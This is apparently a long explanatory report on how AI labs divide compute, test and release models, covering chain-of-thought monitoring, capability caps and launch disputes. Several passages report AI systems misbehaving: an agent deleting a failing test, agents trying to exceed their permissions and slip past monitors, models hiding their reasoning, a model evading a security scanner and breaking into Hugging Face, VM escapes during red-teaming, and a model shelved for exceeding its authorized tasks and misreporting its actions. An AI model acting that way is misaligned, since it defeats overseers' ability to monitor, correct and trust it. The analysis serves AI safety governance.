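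A capabilities head may object that the safety team couldn't use more chips. That is sometimes true, because a team of 25 people can design a limited number of experiments, and a researcher who interviews staff or writes policy needs little compute. The best answer is a queue of approved experiments, listing the chips each one needs and the decision it would inform. A lead who has no such queue should probably ask for more researchers first.

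AI may be weakening this objection. IT之家 reported Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If models can also write and run safety experiments, a small team can use much more compute. People will still need to do some of the work, such as interpreting odd results. But a lab that uses agents to speed up its capabilities research has a weak case for saying its safety research must wait for more staff.

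### Publishing the split and capping capabilities research

Outsiders can't hold a lab to a promise about compute unless they can see where the compute goes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and that independent auditors check the figures. Dean and Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy.

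Under their plan, a lab would log every job that runs on its chips, with details such as the job's owner, chips, and code or data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Because newer chips do more work per hour, the lab would convert chip-hours to a common unit. Otherwise it could give the safety team its oldest chips and still report a generous share.

Their example of such a disclosure describes a hypothetical lab. The blog version of the proposal, by Larsen and Dean (2026), shows how the same lab might look after moving compute out of capabilities research.

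| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because the lab also trains on some of its customers' use, which is listed separately and counted toward capabilities. In the first column, research that doesn't advance capabilities gets 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or about 6%. Anthropic disclosed the same share, although it may have classified research differently.

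Larsen and Dean would limit capabilities work to a fixed share of a lab's compute. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development) by a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to put stronger rules in place.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a cap on research compute slows the discovery of better training methods, whereas delaying a training run does not. If a lab postpones a run but its researchers keep finding better methods, the unused improvements pile up. A rival could steal them before the run starts, and when it does start, the model may improve in a sudden jump.

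Lifland's example is a 10% cap that applies regardless of the evidence of danger. The think tank IFP prefers a conditional version. The first step would be to identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a lab crossed the threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to customers, new applications or safety. Labs would not have to slow down while the risk is low, but somebody has to measure whether a lab has crossed the threshold, and the lab has an interest in the result.

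Capabilities teams could get around a cap by calling their work something else. To try to prevent this, Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This strict definition makes relabeling harder, but it would also put some safety researchers at a disadvantage. Training from human feedback, for example, would have counted as capabilities work, so under a cap its inventors would have had to compete with the capabilities team for a shrinking supply of chips.

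The lab would also disclose descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it counts as safety work, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute counted as safety went to disguised capabilities projects, the sample would include at least one about 96% of the time. If 2% did, the chance would fall to about 45%. Even when the sample includes a disguised project, a reader has to recognize it from a short description that the lab wrote.

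Dean and Larsen also worry that a lab could rent compute elsewhere and leave it out of the report. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when labs are trying to cheat, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could tell whether capabilities research had fallen from 64% to 19% of compute, but not whether a lab that reported 4% for safety research had used any compute for it.

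### Where extra safety compute should come from

A lab that gives its safety team more chips has to take them from customers or from capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare the two options.

The model follows one lab from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The lab gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan presents the results as consequences of such judgments rather than as forecasts.

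Danger accumulates with each month the lab has a dangerous model and with each increase in capability, however quickly that increase happens. The total is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion.

Gan assumes that half of the safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety team's share of compute. Raising that share from 5% to 20% therefore doubles the second half, and total learning speeds up by 50%. The square root accounts for the objection that safety teams get less out of each additional chip.

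A regulator then reduces the danger as far as possible without lowering the value of customers' service by more than 11.5% over the 18 months or delaying any level of capability by more than a year. The following results assume that customers give up all of the extra compute.

| Policy | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| A constant higher share | 14.8% | 58% |
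| One change of share along the way | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

The timing of safety work makes a large difference. Safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. Changing safety's share once gives most of the benefit and is much easier to manage than changing it twelve times.

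When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the twelve-stage policy lowers it to 14%. The policy cuts the cumulative hazard by almost half, as it did when it lowered the chance from 75% to 51%, although the drop in percentage points is much smaller.

Whether to take compute from customers depends on whether the research chips can serve them once the lab has finished. If the chips can do so immediately, customers gain a lot from an early finish, so it is better to take compute from them now and keep research on schedule. If the chips are unsuitable, a delay does little harm, and capabilities research should give up some compute. The best policy with constant shares then cuts research from 50% to about 41% and leaves customers at 45%. It delays the finish by only 1.2 months and lowers the risk to 55%, compared with 58% when the compute comes from customers.

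The answer also changes if research already takes more than about 64% of compute, because each additional chip then speeds up research less. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic's research share could be below 64%. The share may differ at other labs, and Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

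The most important assumption is that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a variant where the danger continues at first and fades as safety knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe is above 99% with or without the extra safety compute. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to match a judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Someone who thinks safety research is less productive than that should expect less benefit from giving it more chips.

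The lab in Gan's model has no interests of its own, and outsiders can see exactly how it uses its chips. A real lab would have reasons to resist, and the regulator would have to rely on the lab's own labels. The model is more useful for estimating how much a transfer of compute would delay the capabilities team. Near the constant 14.8% policy, moving one percentage point of the lab's compute from capabilities research to safety delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. That estimate could help test a capabilities head's claim that such a transfer would set the lab back too far.

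## Choosing research directions when safety and capability goals conflict

Once a team has its chips, it must decide which research to run on them, and three disputes come up repeatedly. A capabilities team may want a method that makes models stronger but harder to oversee. Researchers may want to publish a finding that embarrasses the company. Safety researchers also argue, often among themselves, about whether to work on problems whose solutions would speed up capabilities too.

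### A stronger model that is harder to watch

Most advanced models write out their reasoning in English before answering, in what *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) calls a "scratchpad". Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It is a large part of a model's monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can follow the model's reasoning and detect misbehavior.

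Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test, and it deletes the test instead. The deletion could be a mistake, but if the agent wrote in its reasoning that deleting the test is quicker than fixing the program, a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell it was deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

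Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only while the model needs to write its reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Its authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several outside groups, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper asked developers to test and report how monitorable their models were (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In March 2026 OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

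Then, in early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that helped improve Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, lets a model process the same text several times before it writes anything. According to Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026), it also saves compute. Several of the experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than about rivals copying and extending the technique.

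Pachocki replied on X within hours, in a post that *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", but conceded that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

Pachocki (2026) gave those reasons a few days later in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do much more without writing out their reasoning at all. Pachocki expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

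This defense is not very comforting. A lab can drop a bad technique, but if models become harder to monitor simply because they are more capable, the only thing it can drop is the capability. Mowshowitz calls that the worst case, but doubts that greater capability fully explains the decline, because monitorability fell further than earlier trends suggested.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) reported that some architectural changes help models reason without writing. So does better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the findings suggest that banning one technique would slow the decline rather than stop it.

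#### What the trade looks like in numbers

A hypothetical lab's agents make 200 serious attempts a year to exceed their permissions. Its monitors catch 95% of them and miss 10. A new method would save $60 million a year in compute but lower the catch rate to 85%, tripling the number of misses to 30. The method pays for itself only if the 20 extra misses cost less than $3 million each on average.

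The research head may not notice the damage afterwards. The lab would log 170 attempts instead of 190, and an executive could easily mistake that for better behavior. To find out whether behavior improved, the safety team has to plant test cases whose answers it already knows.

#### Whether readable reasoning is worth protecting

OpenAI staff disagreed publicly about preserving readable reasoning in AI models. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to support long-term safety, and that getting everyone to coordinate around it was a bad strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it.

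Much depends on how soon a replacement is available. One OpenAI employee predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activity would be at least as good. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, doubted it. He had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning when he helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Until somebody demonstrates such a monitor, Shavit has the stronger argument, though Achiam is right that a lab shouldn't rely on only one method.

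#### The attempt at a shared limit

Some OpenAI researchers wanted the labs to set a limit together. Mikita Balesni was coordinating work between companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang also called publicly for a commitment across labs.

OpenAI later dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In October they wrote to its safety oversight bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said Balesni's work had been coordinated with board members and top executives. They denied leaking the story about Astra, which they said had "undermined" their work on limits. The story could plausibly have done so, because a rival that believes OpenAI has already given up readable reasoning has less reason to protect its own.

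Their main research recommendation was that labs "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they rely on it for safety. They also asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups and to honor its promise to embed outside auditors.

Read strictly, the first recommendation would stop far more than recurrent depth. If the November findings are right, it would rule out much of what makes each new model better than the last. A research head who wants to apply it therefore needs a threshold. When OpenAI released Astra, it said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but Mowshowitz complains that this commitment is vague and says OpenAI should name its limits.

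### Findings the company would rather not publish

The best-known publication dispute began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the dangers of large language models. It covered the models' energy use, the biases they learn from web text, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

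Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected, set conditions for staying, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the authors had submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Some Google researchers replied that internal review normally checked for confidential material, not gaps in the literature. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively in at least three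 papers. The paper came out in 2021, so readers can check Dean's criticism against it.

The reports about OpenAI are harder to check. In December 2025, people familiar with the matter told Wired that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate.

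OpenAI says it had widened its economic research and hired its first chief economist, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems.

The dispute at Google was over a finished paper, while the complaint at OpenAI was mostly about what the team felt free to study and publish. Outsiders can't examine studies that were never started. Both accounts of OpenAI could be true, since a team can publish careful work on how people use ChatGPT while avoiding the question of who loses a job.

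Some secrecy is legitimate. Achiam argued during the Astra dispute that publishing technical methods helps others build powerful models, so labs should debate such disclosures carefully first. A manager can keep this concern from becoming a pretext for holding back unflattering papers by asking reviewers for written objections within, say, 14 days, and by tracking which papers they delay. If reviewers delay 2 of 20 flattering papers (10%) but 6 of 10 unflattering ones (60%), they should have to explain the difference, though the explanation may be innocent.

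### Safety research that also speeds up capabilities

Alignment research can also improve products, as training on human feedback did for ChatGPT. Pachocki argues that this is typical and that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress".

Some safety researchers think they should avoid safety work that also improves the product. A model that follows instructions better attracts customers, whose money buys chips for a stronger model. They argue that this brings dangerous models closer, whatever the researcher intended.

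The usual reply is that refusing such work would make safety staff irrelevant. The lab wants obedient models anyway, so the product team would develop the same methods with less thought for how they might fail. The safety team would lose the expertise that gives it bargaining power, and perhaps its access to the newest models. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, added in a 2023 essay that researchers would struggle to study the harder alignment problems before trying the basic solutions. He also thought that withholding the method would mostly have delayed progress and made it more abrupt when it came.

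People can use the reply "somebody else would do it" to excuse almost anything. It is a good argument when three other teams are close to finding the same method, but a poor one when only the safety team has had the idea.

A better test is whether the research shortens the alignment work by more than it shortens the time left to do it. Suppose a lab is 24 months from training a model that its staff can't check, and its alignment plan needs 30 months, which leaves it 6 months short. A new technique would do 8 months of the alignment work but bring the model 3 months closer. The lab would then need 22 months and have 21, which cuts the shortfall to 1 month, so it should go ahead. If the technique brought the model 10 months closer, the lab would have only 14 months, and the shortfall would grow to 8. These estimates are very rough in practice, and publishing the technique may also speed up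 every other lab.

The test is hardest to apply to AI that does research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and wants to use it on alignment, but the same system could improve the next model. *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that an automated alignment researcher and a self-improving AI look like very similar goals. A research head can separate them only by what the finished system uses its compute for, not by project.

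### Three choices for a research head, and how they fail

A research head can have the safety and capabilities teams write a shared roadmap. They might agree, for example, that the lab will try a cheaper architecture in March only if a new monitor is ready by then. This lets them settle the disagreement before either team has put much into the work. The agreement fails when the architecture is ready before the monitor, because a rival's launch then makes the lab reluctant to wait. It also depends on capabilities staff telling the safety team about promising methods early, which labs that fear leaks may discourage.

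A lab can partly enforce its roadmap by reviewing a new method's safety before scaling it up. The lab trains a small model with the method and measures how much its monitors miss. But the results may not hold at full scale. The monitors might catch 94% of the planted test cases in a $3 million trial and only 85% in the $300 million run that follows. Korbak found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, so the lab should repeat the test at several checkpoints during the full run. By the later checkpoints, however, stopping means writing off most of the $300 million.

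A lab can accidentally break a rule that everyone accepts. OpenAI has accidentally rewarded or punished models for what they wrote in their reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach models to hide bad intentions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm mostly reassuring. The evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern.

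An agreement among labs addresses the fear of losing to a less careful rival, because if every lab gives up the $60 million saving, none can use it to undercut the others. In September, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the three had been working together for several weeks. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

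Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that jointly reject a cheaper method may look like a cartel. The labs have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call a ruse.

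Architectures are also trade secrets, so a lab can't easily tell whether its rivals are keeping their word. Dean Ball of OpenAI compared the public quarrel over Astra to arguing about a company's finances without audited accounts. Europe's code of practice helps a little. Constantin reports that it turns the monitorability reporting proposed in 2025 into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

The labs would also have to agree on what to measure. If they banned only recurrent depth, each could lose just as much monitorability by training a bigger model. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, called agreeing on acceptable results "a non-trivial problem" and warned that there may be little time to solve it.

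## Setting the launch date and the time for testing

Training a model produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions, and the lab releases the final one. Most of the safety team's testing happens between that checkpoint and the launch, usually in this order:

1. The safety team runs evaluations, which test what the model can do (for example, whether it can help make a biological weapon) and how it behaves.
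2. Outside testers get access and look for problems that the lab's own staff missed.
3. Engineers fix what the testers found, by retraining the model, adding a filter or removing a feature.
4. Testers repeat the tests that the fixes could have affected, since a fix for one flaw can cause another.
5. The safety team writes a report on the results, which the lab usually publishes.
6. Executives decide whether to launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation first.

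### Why delays come out of testing

Suppose a lab has announced a launch for June 29 and expects the final checkpoint on June 1. That leaves 28 days, which the safety lead divides into 10 for evaluations, 7 for outside testing, 4 for fixes, 4 for retesting, 2 for the report and 1 for the decision.

Training then runs late, and the checkpoint arrives on June 16, leaving 13 days. Retesting still takes 4 of them, so the team has 9 days for work that was supposed to take 24.

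If a project was planned to take 300 days, a 15-day delay is an overrun of just 5%. The capabilities team could reasonably call that a success, but the delay has used up more than half of the testing time.

The delay shortens testing because testing comes last and has no natural end. The lab can't launch an untrained model, but testers can stop at almost any point and still have some results to report. Even if the lab cuts the time for fixes, the report and the decision from 7 days to 3, the testers get 6 days instead of 17. If they have a 10% chance each day of finding a particular flaw, their chance of finding it before launch falls from 83% to 47%. The report may look much the same either way, because nobody can list the flaws that the testers didn't find.

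A short schedule also makes it harder to act on bad news. A safety lead who finds a flaw two days before the launch has to ask the chief executive to cancel an event, whereas on day 3 of a 28-day schedule they could have asked engineers to fix it.

### GPT-4o: a week, or nine days

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three people said the company planned it "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

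A source told Kahn and colleagues that the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The two reports may have counted the same work differently. According to the source, safety staff pleaded with Mira Murati for more time, and she said the launch date could not change. Google was about to show new AI features at its developer conference on May 14, and OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from them. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

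Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognized that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

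The accounts agree that testing was rushed but differ mainly over whether it was good enough. Kahn and colleagues reported that the safety team's preliminary assessment was favorable, but OpenAI had not fully finished or verified its testing by launch. A researcher later found that GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their views or actions. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium" and had said it would not release a model with a high rating. The company replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

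Outsiders can't tell who was right about the scores, but more time would have helped either way. If the later tests were right, OpenAI could have found the problem before the launch, and if they were flawed, it could have fixed the method before anyone had to rely on it. Safe use by many people is also weak evidence about persuasion, since people who have been manipulated often don't know it.

The fallback plan is worth copying because it would have let OpenAI respond to a bad test result by giving up some of the model's quality rather than the whole launch. That makes bad results easier for a safety team to report and for executives to accept.

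### o1, and the fall from months to days

The dispute over o1, which OpenAI released that September, was about fundraising as well as competition. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to release the model almost as soon as it was trained, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. The company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at the time.

Some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough. The post-training team, which makes a trained model more helpful and safer, normally finishes before a launch but was still refining o1 weeks after its release. OpenAI did limit the release to a less capable preview and a small version for mathematics and coding. The two board members who defended the release cited its "rigorous evaluations". The account of the internal argument relies heavily on one source, so it is less certain than the account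 of GPT-4o.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test its models from months to days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) adds that OpenAI launched Deep Research that February and GPT-4.1 in April before publishing a safety report for either. When a report comes out after the launch, customers and outside experts can't use it to question the launch beforehand, even if the model was tested.

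Shorter testing isn't always worse, because a lab can automate many tests and a small update may need fewer of them than a new model. Manual review is harder to speed up, such as when a biologist has to work through the model's answers.

### The case for moving fast

Some problems only appear in real use. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that testers can't find every problem that internet users will find after a release, so labs should set their safety thresholds with room to spare. A product head can use the same fact to argue for releasing a model early, while its mistakes are still small.

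In July 2026, OpenAI described a model, used only by its own staff, that could work on its own for long periods and had found a way around a security scanner. Each step looked acceptable by itself, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new evaluations from such incidents. A lab can therefore learn a lot from real use before it has any customers for a model, which weakens the case for an early public launch.

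Small, frequent releases can also be safer than large, rare ones. If a lab releases four modest upgrades a year and the third causes trouble, engineers have only a few changes to check and can go back to the second. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within four days of releasing it. An annual release would combine all four upgrades, and users would have no experience with the versions in between. Delaying a launch can even make the next release a larger step if the lab keeps training stronger models in the meantime.

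This works for mistakes that people notice and the lab can reverse, but not for a model that helps someone make a weapon, because withdrawing the model won't take back the instructions.

The third argument for speed is competition, which matters for security as well as sales. Jakub Pachocki wrote that securing infrastructure and protecting against rogue agents will require powerful, aligned AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). If so, a late release could leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. But Pachocki also warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness and called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd.

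A manager can test the competitive argument by asking what the company would lose by waiting one more week. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-4o by a week, it would have lost the chance to upstage Google's conference. That chance had some value, but it is hard to believe the company's future depended on it.

### Robinson's objection to trial and error

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He left after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces the main passages.

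Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are getting larger as AI systems become more capable. His main example was the break-in at Hugging Face. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

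The claim that failures are getting bigger is more important than the claim that trial and error produces them. To see why with invented numbers, suppose a lab has 8 serious failures in one year, costing $1 million each. It halves the number every year, but the cost of each failure triples as its models become more powerful. In the second year it has 4 failures costing $3 million each, and in the third it has 2 costing $9 million each. A manager who only counts incidents would see a drop of three quarters and think the process was working, even though the total cost had risen from $8 million to $18 million.

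It is uncertain whether real losses are growing like this. One large break-in fits Robinson's argument but can't establish a trend. The comparison with aviation is also less clear than it looks, because airlines learned many of their safety rules by investigating crashes. They had the advantage that no single crash could threaten everyone.

OpenAI partly agrees with Robinson. Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The goal it described was the kind of "safety case" used in other dangerous industries, an organized argument that a system is safe enough. But it said that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

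In reply to Robinson, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was improving its security, training, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. He added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and OpenAI had just done both. But his reply didn't address Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes.

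The release schedule makes that complaint plausible. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. If each launch needs 28 days of testing, a team on that schedule starts testing the next model before finishing the previous one.

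Robinson praised his former colleagues as smart and hardworking, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He didn't think new rules or laws would be enough without a change of culture, but he wanted stronger incentives for safety from outside the companies.

### The delays of 2026

Labs do sometimes slow down. Two of the three best-known cases of 2026 affected training, and the third was a canceled launch.

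In August, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said that right after the Hugging Face break-in, it had already paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Safety and alignment research had priority in moving to the more secure systems, so the pause affected some teams more than others.

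The time seems to have been useful. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company used its strongest models to attack its new defenses as it prepared to resume frontier training. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

Constantin reported that Pachocki and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly explained the August slowdown. Pachocki also briefed reporters with Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research. Their statements show that senior research leaders supported the slowdown, but not who first asked for it, who objected or whether Senator Sanders's threat influenced the decision. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down.

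In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and one of whether it reported its actions honestly. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

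OpenAI's cancellation of a model is the clearest public example of test results stopping a launch. Researchers raised the concerns that led to the cancellation, according to coverage quoted in The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026). It is unclear from the public reports who those researchers were or whether the product team resisted. The decision was probably easier than most because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so customers already had a strong model.

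On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety staff had asked for the delay or for a longer one.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate how long holding the run would delay dangerous capabilities. The median was only 2 to 3 days, which they thought was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay is short because research continues while the run is on hold.

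Anthropic's other experiment involves a shorter wait but may have a larger effect, because it applies to every new model rather than to one run. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with capabilities research. The forecasters estimate that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks.

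These estimates come from a model of AI progress, and Lifland says that similar figures for longer waiting periods are highly uncertain. They also measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work before a run could still be valuable if it prevents a break-in during the run. A safety lead who asks for a delay should therefore say whether it is meant to finish a particular safeguard or to slow AI progress. The first kind of delay can end when the safeguard works, but the second has to be much longer or apply to research as well.

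### Protecting the time for testing

In the invented case, the checkpoint was 15 days late and the lab had planned 28 days of work after it. The table compares the lab's options, assuming that each day of delay costs $400,000 in lost sales, as with the shopping agent.

| Rule | Days from checkpoint to launch | Delay to launch | Cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the announced date | 13 | None | None |
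| Allow at least 21 days from the final checkpoint | 21 | 8 days | $3.2 million |
| Set the date only after the results | 28 | 15 days | $6 million |
| Do 10 days of the tests during training | 18 | 5 days | $2 million |

A minimum test period is easy to check, and it makes the teams that cause a delay share the consequences. Its weakness is that a product team in a hurry can call a checkpoint "final" and keep changing it during testing. But if every change restarts the test period, engineers will hesitate to fix small flaws late in the process. One compromise is to restart the full 21 days after any retraining, but to require only the 4 days of retesting after a change to a filter. The lab would also need a shorter minimum for small updates, and people will argue about what counts as small.

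Setting the launch date after the test results are in removes the pressure to finish by a deadline, since no launch event has been planned. But it makes coordinating with customers and the press harder, and testing can drag on if nobody has agreed how much is enough. The safety team should therefore write down the tests and the passing scores before the checkpoint arrives. For example, the lab could refuse to launch any model that does worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized tasks, a test GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed. A lab that can't leave the date open could announce a season rather than a day.

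Testing during training finds problems when they are easier to fix. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that labs' policies typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. In a statement to WIRED, OpenAI's Mark Chen said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in model and launch decisions. But the model keeps changing during training, as Astra did, so the lab still has to repeat the most important tests on the final checkpoint.

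Testing before launch also comes too late for some risks. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a longer wait before launch would have made no difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. A lab could also require a minimum test period before it gives a new model to thousands of employees and their agents.

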